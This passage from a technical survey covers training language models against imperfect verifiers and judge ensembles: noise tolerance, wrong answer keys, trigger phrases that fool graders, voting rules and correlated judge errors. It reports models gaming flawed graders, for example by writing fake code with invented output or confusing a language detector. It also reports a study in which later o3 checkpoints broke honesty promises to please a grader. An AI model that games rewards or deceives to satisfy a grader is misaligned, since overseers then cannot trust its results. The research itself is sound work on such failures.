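Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that training can tolerate even more noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed all the scores for a random share of the questions. With 40% reversed, J is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. The result also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B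 collapsed at 30% in the same study, although J was still 0.4.

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all answers to a question because they expected that reversing them for single answers would only slow training. Plesner and colleagues found single-answer reversals more harmful. The results may differ because Lv and colleagues updated the model using a learned baseline instead of comparing answers within a group.

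In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded 40 phrases common in good mathematical reasoning instead of checking answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model re-examined its solutions for so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. The phrases accompanied good reasoning at first, but the reward became harmful once the model could get more of it by re-examining its work repeatedly. Errors of this kind differ from random flips because the generator can change how often they occur.

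### Wrong answers that the model already favours

A correct checker still gives wrong verdicts if its answer key is wrong. Earlier work had trained models on keys made from a model's own wrong answers and reported little harm. Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined that data in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the earlier checker had failed to recognize correct answers written in a different form.

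After training on the 12,769 problems left after removing those with correct answer keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format. The average loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

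These errors are worse than random ones because J is negative on the affected questions. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the key contains the popular wrong answer, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so FNR is 1, FPR is 0.5 and J is −0.5. Zhu and Kang report that the model earned 149% more reward from wrong keys than from right ones, because it already tended to give the answers in the wrong keys. They call this a confirmation bias loop. It also reduced the share of problems the model could solve when given several attempts at each, by up to 6.1 points compared with before training.

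Accuracy on new problems still didn't fall to zero, as it did in the anti-learning run of Rad and colleagues, probably because each wrong key is a different wrong answer, so learning one doesn't teach the model a general way of being wrong. The effect also seems to depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar experiment using each model's most frequent wrong answer among 96 samples as the key. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the keys were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but generalised less well. An automatic checker identified the wrong answers, so some of these keys may have been right, as some were in the data that Zhu and Kang corrected.

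Human errors in answer keys did comparable damage. Zhu and Kang examined 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones. A method that adjusts the update for known error rates did not close the gap on either the mathematics or the query data.

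### Errors that delay, stall or collapse training

Random flips keep FPR and FNR constant throughout training, but with systematic errors both rates can change as the generator learns. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding known flaws to a perfect verifier. The researchers trained two models for 500 steps to add and subtract decimal numbers, in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The problems were freshly generated, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Both models initially got about 20% of answers right. The table gives the percentage each got right on 500 new problems after training.

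| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
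| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

"Delay" means that accuracy stays below that of the clean run for a while and then reaches a similar level. OLMo with half its right answers rejected fits this definition only loosely, because it was still 13.5 points behind at the end.

In the plateau cases, the FPR can climb to almost 1. With the 10% tolerance, it did so within about 50 steps, since a near miss is easier to produce than an exact sum. Nearly every answer then scores 1, so the model can't learn from the scores which answers are better. It keeps the ability it had, though. When Qwen learned to begin with "Certainly", training stopped making right answers more frequent, but the model still produced at least one right answer in sixteen attempts on 90% of problems, compared with 91% after clean training.

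The "python" trigger did more damage because the models began to write imitation code followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. The output was usually wrong, but these answers scored 1 regardless, so the updates made the models more likely to write them and less likely to work through the sum.

False negatives were far less harmful, even in an extreme case. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic after a long delay.

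This verifier started with J near zero because it accepted almost nothing. The "python" verifier could start with J near 1 because few answers contained the word. Yet training collapsed with the "python" verifier and was only delayed with the other, so J measured at the start of training can rank two verifiers in the wrong order. The same problem appeared when the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers accepted but made the results worse, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

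Judge models also make exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi describe training runs in which judges accepted empty or stock answers, and the generator came to produce little else.

### What makes a trigger dangerous

Egashira and colleagues explain why one word stalls training and another ruins it by defining the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. In the babysitting example, only answer 5 mentions a bonus. Three of the five answers are right, so a perfect verifier's scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Answer 5, which is wrong, has an advantage of (0 − 0.6)/0.49 = −1.2. The trigger "bonus" therefore has a conditional advantage of −1.2 and a frequency of 0.2.

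The researchers tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers in separate training runs of OLMo. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
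| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as the trigger's frequency times its conditional advantage. This product measures how strongly training with a perfect verifier would initially make the trigger more or less common. A clearly negative product predicts collapse, a slightly negative one predicts little harm, and a positive one predicts a plateau. The product works better for sorting triggers into these groups than as a smooth scale, because outcomes differ so much between −0.008 and −0.017.

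The model of Rad and colleagues suggests why the trigger's frequency matters. An answer with the trigger always scores 1, but so does a right answer without it. In their equations, when several ways of answering earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start takes over because the updates reinforce it most often. Ordinary right answers would therefore displace wrong answers containing a rare trigger, but wrong answers containing a common trigger can displace the right ones. A trigger that appears in right answers spreads with them until every answer contains it and scores stop varying.

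To ruin training, a trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" caused a false acceptance 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was almost as fast as with a clean verifier. Code-like answers then earned an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for right answers, so the models gained more by answering correctly.

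The starting model also matters. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word did no harm. The same model collapsed under most tolerances for near misses, though these had only stalled the untrained models. Flaws tied to answer length mostly caused delays, because models have trouble hitting an exact length. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same three outcomes as the smaller models.

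### How often to consult an oracle

If a trusted verifier (an oracle) takes too many resources to use throughout training, it can alternate with the flawed one. Egashira and colleagues found that using the oracle on one step in ten was mostly enough to reduce a plateau to a delay. But with sparse access, the "python" runs still collapsed, only slightly later, and preventing the collapse required the oracle on every second step.

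Training with the oracle usually did not remove the trigger. The models learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers, and the flawed verifier's false positive rate (FPR) still rose to 1. From then on, the flawed verifier gave every answer the same score and contributed nothing to the update, so all further learning came from the oracle's steps. In the collapse case, replacing the oracle with the flawed verifier on half the steps therefore saves little, because the model learns nothing from those steps.

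### Why random rewards can appear to work

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that seems to contradict this theory. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random scores, for which J is zero and the theory predicts drift. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct scores. Random scores had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

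One explanation is the cap that many training methods place on how far an update can change a token's probability. The cap affects common and rare tokens differently, so random scores can strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen often writes its reasoning as code, which may help with these problems. But code-style reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama also gained from such scores on two types of logic task, although it almost never used code before or after training.

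Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to this contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards could then help by making the model recall or format answers it had already learned.

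Gupta and Joshi also describe work that credits the strength of the starting model, on the grounds that the cap's effect is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family gain too. They regard the question as open because the studies used different prompts, caps and models. The contamination evidence seems strongest for MATH-500. If almost any reward raises a model's score on a familiar test, noise looks less harmful there than it is. This affects how to read the other experiments, because Lv and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model and MATH-500, and of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

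### Models that aim at the grader

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a model had to produce a trigger by chance before training could reinforce it. A model that reasons about what its grader accepts might find a flaw more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes models more inclined to follow the grader. It used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

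The researchers made two copies of each version of the model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The difference between the copies shows how much the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

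The copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time for an early version, and 87% and 9% for a late version, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A similar trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation mark. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

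Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether the later versions found more errors in a real verifier. Still, the trend is a reason not to rely on a trigger being rare at the start. A model that can work out what earns reward may produce a rare trigger on purpose, and more training seems to make it more inclined to do so.

### What reducing variance can and cannot fix

The claims that an imperfect verifier is good enough and that noisy data is destructive concern different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips at every step, so right answers still earned more reward than wrong ones over many steps. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys stayed the same throughout training and matched mistakes the model already made. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two claims this way, and J is consistent with their explanation because it is positive for the random flips and negative on the questions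 with wrong keys.

They class such wrong keys as errors that a model cannot exploit, because no phrase or format triggers them. That is true for new questions, but on the training questions the model learned to give the wrong answers that earned reward. The boundary between exploitable and harmless errors is therefore less sharp than they suggest.

J can also fall without any exploitation, as it did for the verifier in the previous section that had caught every error it could detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's.

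Remedies that only reduce variance, such as averaging repeated scores, mostly speed up training. They can't correct a wrong answer key, because every repetition uses the same key, and they don't lower the average score of an answer that contains a trigger.

Taking a majority vote of a judge's calls instead of averaging them can make a trigger phrase more dangerous. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers containing the phrase 80% of the time, independently at each call. A majority of nine calls accepts them 98% of the time. In the "python" experiment, training could recover from a trigger with roughly the first acceptance rate, but one with roughly the second destroyed it. If the phrase fools the judge less than half the time, the vote makes false acceptances rarer, and the generator gains less from using the phrase.

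## Combining several judges

A phrase that fools one judge on every call may not fool another with different weaknesses. This is the main reason to train against an ensemble, a group of judges whose scores are combined into one. How much an ensemble helps depends mostly on how often its judges make the same mistakes.

### From several scores to one update

Suppose three judges score answer 5 of the babysitting example, the wrong answer with the invented bonus. A language model gives it 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. A reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, gives it 1 and gives other answers scores from −4 to 6. The third judge outputs only yes or no, and it outputs yes for this answer.

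After choosing the judges, the designer has to put their scores on one scale. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract each judge's mean from its scores and divide by its spread, with the mean and spread calculated on answers set aside for this purpose. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, map each judge's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. Their method converts the three scores to 0.67, 0.5 and 1.

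The designer then weights the judges. Equal weights give a combined score of 0.72. If the reward model is known to be the most reliable and gets a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others, the score falls to 0.63. The designer could also take the minimum, which is 0.5, or turn each score into a vote. With a threshold of 0.6, two judges accept the answer and one rejects it, so it passes under a majority vote but not under a unanimity rule. The update then uses the combined score like any other score, typically after subtracting a baseline.

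### How much averaging removes

Suppose that each of M judges gives an answer's true quality plus an error with mean zero and variance σ². Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the average error is the sum of all M variances and all M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

Var = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)rσ²] / M² = σ² · [1 + (M − 1)r] / M

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is σ²/M. Otherwise it equals the variance of a smaller number of independent judges:

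M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.44 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.3 | 1.05 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average r of 0.44 for nine leading language models comparing pairs of responses. In the worked example of the variance inequality, nine such judges would lower the verifier variance from 4 to 2.0 and raise the largest safe step from 0.22 to 0.29, compared with 0.37 for nine independent judges.

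Afrin and Shihab explain the limit by splitting each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u specific to each judge. Averaging M judges leaves an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/M, so adding judges reduces only the judge-specific term.

Disagreement among the judges reflects only u, the error they don't share, so it can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are exactly what accurate judges would give if long answers were better by that amount. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that these two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as human labels, or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

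Selection magnifies the error that remains after averaging. If a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, the ensemble overrates that answer by at most √(2v · ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. This bound leaves out any constant offset on the question and assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. For one judge with σ² = 1 and 100 answers, the bound is 3.0. Nine judges with r = 0.44 lower it to 2.1, but it returns to 3.0 at about 10,000 answers. With nine such judges, a system can therefore search roughly the square of the original number of answers before the bound is as loose as it was with one judge. Training also searches for high scores, and it can run for a long time.

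### Average, majority or unanimity

Voting, unlike averaging, can change the error rates and therefore J. Suppose three independent judges each have an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2. A majority vote accepts a wrong answer if at least two judges do, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. It rejects a right answer with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. Requiring all three judges to accept lowers the FPR to 0.1³ = 0.001 but raises the FNR to 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

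The table gives the average score under each rule for right answers, ordinary wrong answers, and wrong answers containing a phrase that always fools one or two of the judges.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | J | Wrong, fools one judge | Wrong, fools two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the verdicts | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Majority | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 0.51 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
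| At least one accepts | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |

If the judges' errors are random, majority vote is the best of these rules for a policy-gradient update because it has the highest J. Majority vote fails when a phrase causes two of the three judges to accept wrong answers, because wrong answers containing the phrase then score higher than right ones. Those wrong answers still score much lower than right ones under unanimity, and slightly lower under the plain average.

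Unanimity is therefore preferable when the generator can learn to trigger false positives and produces enough right answers that losing half of them does little harm. It also suits fine-tuning on accepted answers when questions are hard. If only 10% of the generator's answers are right, right answers make up 47% of those a single judge accepts, 78% of those a majority accepts and 98% of those all three accept. However, requiring unanimity slows learning and may bias it towards the styles of right answer that every judge accepts.

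Some evidence favours a strict rule for accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi report that most answers on which verifiers disagreed were wrong, which suggests that judges accept answers too readily. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes *ZeroGUI*, a training method for agents that operate computer interfaces. To reduce false positives, *ZeroGUI* requires several judgements of an agent's screenshots to be unanimous.

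These figures hold only if the judges' errors are independent. If the three judges always made the same mistakes, every rule in the table would give the same verdict as a single judge.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

Kohli's panel consisted of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. On three tasks, the models judged how short texts relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each item in these tasks had been labelled by 100 people. On the fourth task, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses. For each judge, Kohli marked every item 1 if the judge was wrong and 0 if it was right. Kohli then correlated these lists for all 36 pairs of judges and put the average correlation into the formula for M_eff.

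| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other tasks, although finding that judge requires labels. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when we would expect fewer than one if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the expected 0.02% or so, which considerably weakens the case for relying on unanimity.

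A panel has "two effective votes" when its average error rate on an item varies as much as that of two independent judges. This number doesn't fully determine how a vote will perform. Afrin and Shihab point to a related result that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the judges fail together. Judges can also make correlated errors because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli simulated independent judges whose error rates rose with human disagreement about an item, and this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Some items are ambiguous, and the majority label may not be the only reasonable answer to them. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a vote.

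Judges from different developers could still make similar errors. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective number on MNLI fell to 1.94.

Repeated samples from one model are even more alike. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by sampling the same judge several times on LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons. Correlations between the samples' errors were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With Qwen3-1.7B, juries of one, three and five were right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. The rise is probably chance, because it amounts to only eight comparisons and because adding independent votes from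 a judge that is right less than half the time should make the majority less accurate. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

Using a stronger judge helped far more than adding more judges. Replacing Qwen3-1.7B with the 4-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on LLMBar to 61.7%. But none of the upgrades between successive MiniMax releases brought a significant gain. The strongest judges also still had some biases. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, compared with 32% for Qwen3-1.7B.

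High confidence doesn't make an error less likely to be shared. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 mistakes that a specialised judging model had made with high confidence and showed the same items to three language models. The models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats were expected. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered comparison of judges from different providers, found that conclusions confirmed by a second judge were more often right. The improvement came entirely from screening out the mistakes of one judge that agreed poorly with people. The experiment was small, with three judges and nine systems, but it suggests that an ensemble can help by limiting the damage from a bad judge even when the good judges add little to one another.

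### Estimating accuracy without labels

A designer who knows how accurate each judge is can give the better ones more weight. Weaver, the method of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, estimates those accuracies mostly from how often the judges agree. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose that half the answers are right, and that each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and errs independently. Let aᵢ be twice the accuracy of judge i, minus 1, so that a perfect judge has a = 1 and a coin flip has a = 0. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, and from this it follows that

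2 · Pr(judges i and j agree) − 1 = aᵢ · aⱼ

Suppose three judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The first and second agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve the first judge and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So a₁ is 0.8, which gives the first judge's accuracy as 90% without using any labels.

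The products would be the same if all three judges were wrong as often as they are now right, so the method has to assume that most judges are better than chance.

Weaver solves a more general version in which each judge has separate rates for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. It rescales the scores, turns them into yes-or-no votes, discards judges that accept or reject almost everything, and uses gradient descent to fit the rates to the observed agreement between judges. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions to set the thresholds and the share of right answers. It then applies Bayes' rule to the votes to calculate the probability that an answer is right. If the 90% judge in the example accepts an answer and the other two reject it, that probability is 49%, whereas a majority vote would reject the answer.

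Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied this to 33 judges and reward models. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 answers and the system picked one. The averages over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions were as follows:

| Way of choosing the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Equal-weight average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
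| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

On difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), Weaver reached 72.1%, compared with 47.4% for choosing the most common answer. In one comparison, discarding judges with very high or very low acceptance rates before combining the votes raised the average from 79.4% to 85.2%.

This looks inconsistent with Kohli's finding that better weights hardly help. Weighting by accuracy and a standard method for estimating error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and independent judges. The difference probably comes from the judges. Kohli's nine had similar error rates on MNLI, between 28% and 36%, so reweighting them could change little. The judges in Weaver's pool differed by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a right answer, and the average correlation between their scores was only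 about 0.03. Accurate judges' scores would be correlated because they would all depend on which answers were right, so such a low correlation suggests that many of the judges were poor. Much of Weaver's gain may come from identifying the poor judges.

Shared errors also distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose the 80% and 70% judges share a bias and agree on 75% of answers instead of 62%, with everything else unchanged. The same calculation then estimates their accuracies at 93% and 79%, and ranks the best judge last at 78%. This happens because agreement raises a judge's estimated accuracy even when the judges agree on a wrong answer.

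### Modelling the shared errors

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate agreement that reflects an answer's quality from agreement caused by other hidden factors, such as length or style. It assumes that the judges' scores depend on quality and on one or more of these other factors, which leave different patterns in the scores. Quality should move nearly all the judges' scores together, while a preference for long answers may affect some judges more than others.

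One version of CARE inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits the result into a sparse part, which captures direct links between a few judges, and a part built from a small number of broad patterns. It takes the strongest pattern as its estimate of quality and weights each judge by how strongly they follow it. A second version, for yes-or-no scores and preferences, uses the sparse part to form three roughly independent groups of judges. It then identifies the hidden factors from how the three groups vary together, much as the example above works out the accuracies of three independent judges.

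Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on fixed datasets with 11 to 20 judges. It had the lowest error on all six scoring tasks, up to 26.8% lower than a majority vote, and the highest accuracy on five of six classification and preference tasks. But its accuracy depends on which version is used. On one preference set, the second version was right 69.5% of the time, a simple majority vote 62.6%, and the first version 54.3%.

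CARE also reduced an exploitable error. When the whole response was "Thought process:", a majority of the judges accepted it 67% of the time, while the second version of CARE never did. For the word "Solution", the rate fell only from 56% to 37%. In the "python" experiment of Egashira and colleagues, a trigger that worked half the time wasn't worth exploiting, so a reduction of this size could matter, but that depends on how often the same judges give right answers a score of 1.

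The weak point is the assumption that quality is the strongest pattern, which is plausible for ordinary answers but less so late in training. By then, the generator may have learned to produce answers that differ mainly in how well they appeal to a bias the judges share. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings, which provides the kind of outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab show is otherwise missing.

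### Ensembles as the training reward

Most of the evidence so far comes from judging fixed answers or choosing one answer from many. Fewer experiments train a model against an ensemble of judges. The oldest of these used reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns from predicted human preferences. They addressed over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while actual quality falls.

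*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. It used a larger reward model in place of human preferences. When the system selected the best of many answers, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty prevented over-optimisation, but the mean did not when the training labels had 25% noise. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

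Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models beat a single reward model. Ensembles whose members had been pretrained separately did better than ensembles of copies of one pretrained model that differed only in their final training. But some flaws appeared in every member, and the language model trained against them still exploited those flaws. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, adding more of them makes training converge to the policy that is best according to the biased average.

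Two later experiments used ensembles of judges with GRPO. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with rubrics and evaluated it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The model scored 0.257 before training. With the same rubrics, its final score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge. Training with the average of two judges, which had led to scores of 0.296 and 0.338 when used alone, gave 0.307.

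They then made two changes. The first weights each judge by its confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. If one judge puts all its probability on 4, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. If another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 1/2. The combined rating is (4 + 1.5)/1.5 = 3.67, compared with 3.5 for the plain average. The second change excludes answers on which the judges' ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale. They replace such an answer's score with the group's mean, which gives it an advantage of zero, so it has no effect on the update.

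| Judges and method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers excluded | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both changes | 0.364 |

The ensemble's lead of 0.025 over the best single judge may be less reliable than it looks. On a 1,000-question subset, the score was 0.314 with no answers excluded, 0.273 with 2% excluded, and 0.330 with 5% excluded. Such large differences from small changes in the threshold suggest that scores vary between training runs by more than 0.025. On GPQA Diamond, where Liu and colleagues trained five times per setting, the ensemble led by 0.412 to 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

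Excluding disputed answers also can't remove a bias that both judges share. If both prefer longer responses, for example, length won't cause them to disagree. After training with any one of four single judges, the share of responses that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to between 16% and 97%. Liu and colleagues add that the exclusion rule may discard cases where one judge correctly detects a safety problem that the other misses.

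PyTorch's *Supercharging LLMs Scalable RL with torchforge and Weaver* reports the other experiment, which used Weaver as the reward and compared it with a single reward model and with training on labelled answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Weaver closed 50% to 65% of the gap between the single reward model and training with labels on three benchmarks, and for a 32-billion-parameter model 35% to 54%. The smaller model reached 77.5% on MATH-500, 5.8 points below training with labels, which implies about 67% with the single reward model. This is the most direct evidence that combining judges can improve self-training. But the experiment didn't test a plain average of the same judges or the best judge alone, so the gain could come from weighting, from averaging, or from the weakness of the single reward model.

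Neither experiment tracked the correlation between judges' errors during training. It may well rise, because an answer that every judge overrates gets a higher reward than one that only one judge overrates. Training against an ensemble should therefore favour errors that its members share, so an effective number of judges measured before training is probably too high for the later stages.

### Cost and the choice of judges

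Correlation between judges makes an ensemble a worse use of compute. With r = 0.44, using the four judges in the worked example of the variance inequality is equivalent to making the batch 1.27 times as large, compared with 1.6 times if the judges were uncorrelated. The four judges then use less compute than the equivalent larger batch only if judging an answer takes less than about a tenth of the compute needed to generate it and train on it, compared with a quarter for uncorrelated judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the overhead of ensembles in this kind of training prohibitive and instead trains a single reward model to estimate its own uncertainty.

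An ensemble takes less compute if its judges share most of their network. In a small test, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found that it performed about as well as three separate models. However, the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that judges with the same pretrained network will share more errors.

Distillation uses the separate judges only once, to train a smaller model that replaces them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from a question and an answer. On GPQA Diamond, it retained 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy while reducing the compute for verification by 99.97%, and it added only 0.57% to the compute for generating the answers. The small model was trained on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested on the other 20%, so this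 result doesn't show how well it would score the unfamiliar answers that a generator produces later in training. It also inherits whatever errors the ensemble shares, and may add some of its own that the generator could exploit.

Since the number of judges matters so little, choosing them well is more useful than adding more. Kohli's estimates became stable with about 200 labelled items, so most projects could label enough to measure the correlations between their own judges. Five judges provided 90% of the effective votes of all nine. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. Picking only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Halving the average correlation to 0.20 would raise the effective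 number to 3.5, which is higher than the panel could reach by adding any number of judges with the original correlation.

One way to get judges with different errors is to include programs. Zhao and colleagues added eight simple scoring programs, written by GPT-4o, to a panel of language models, and CARE's error was then 15.2% lower than that of a majority vote. But a judge with different errors can still make an ensemble worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had an FNR of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%. If their errors are independent, accepting every answer that either judge accepts reduces the FNR to 1.7% but raises the FPR to 33.6%. J falls to 0.65, from 0.90 for the checker alone.

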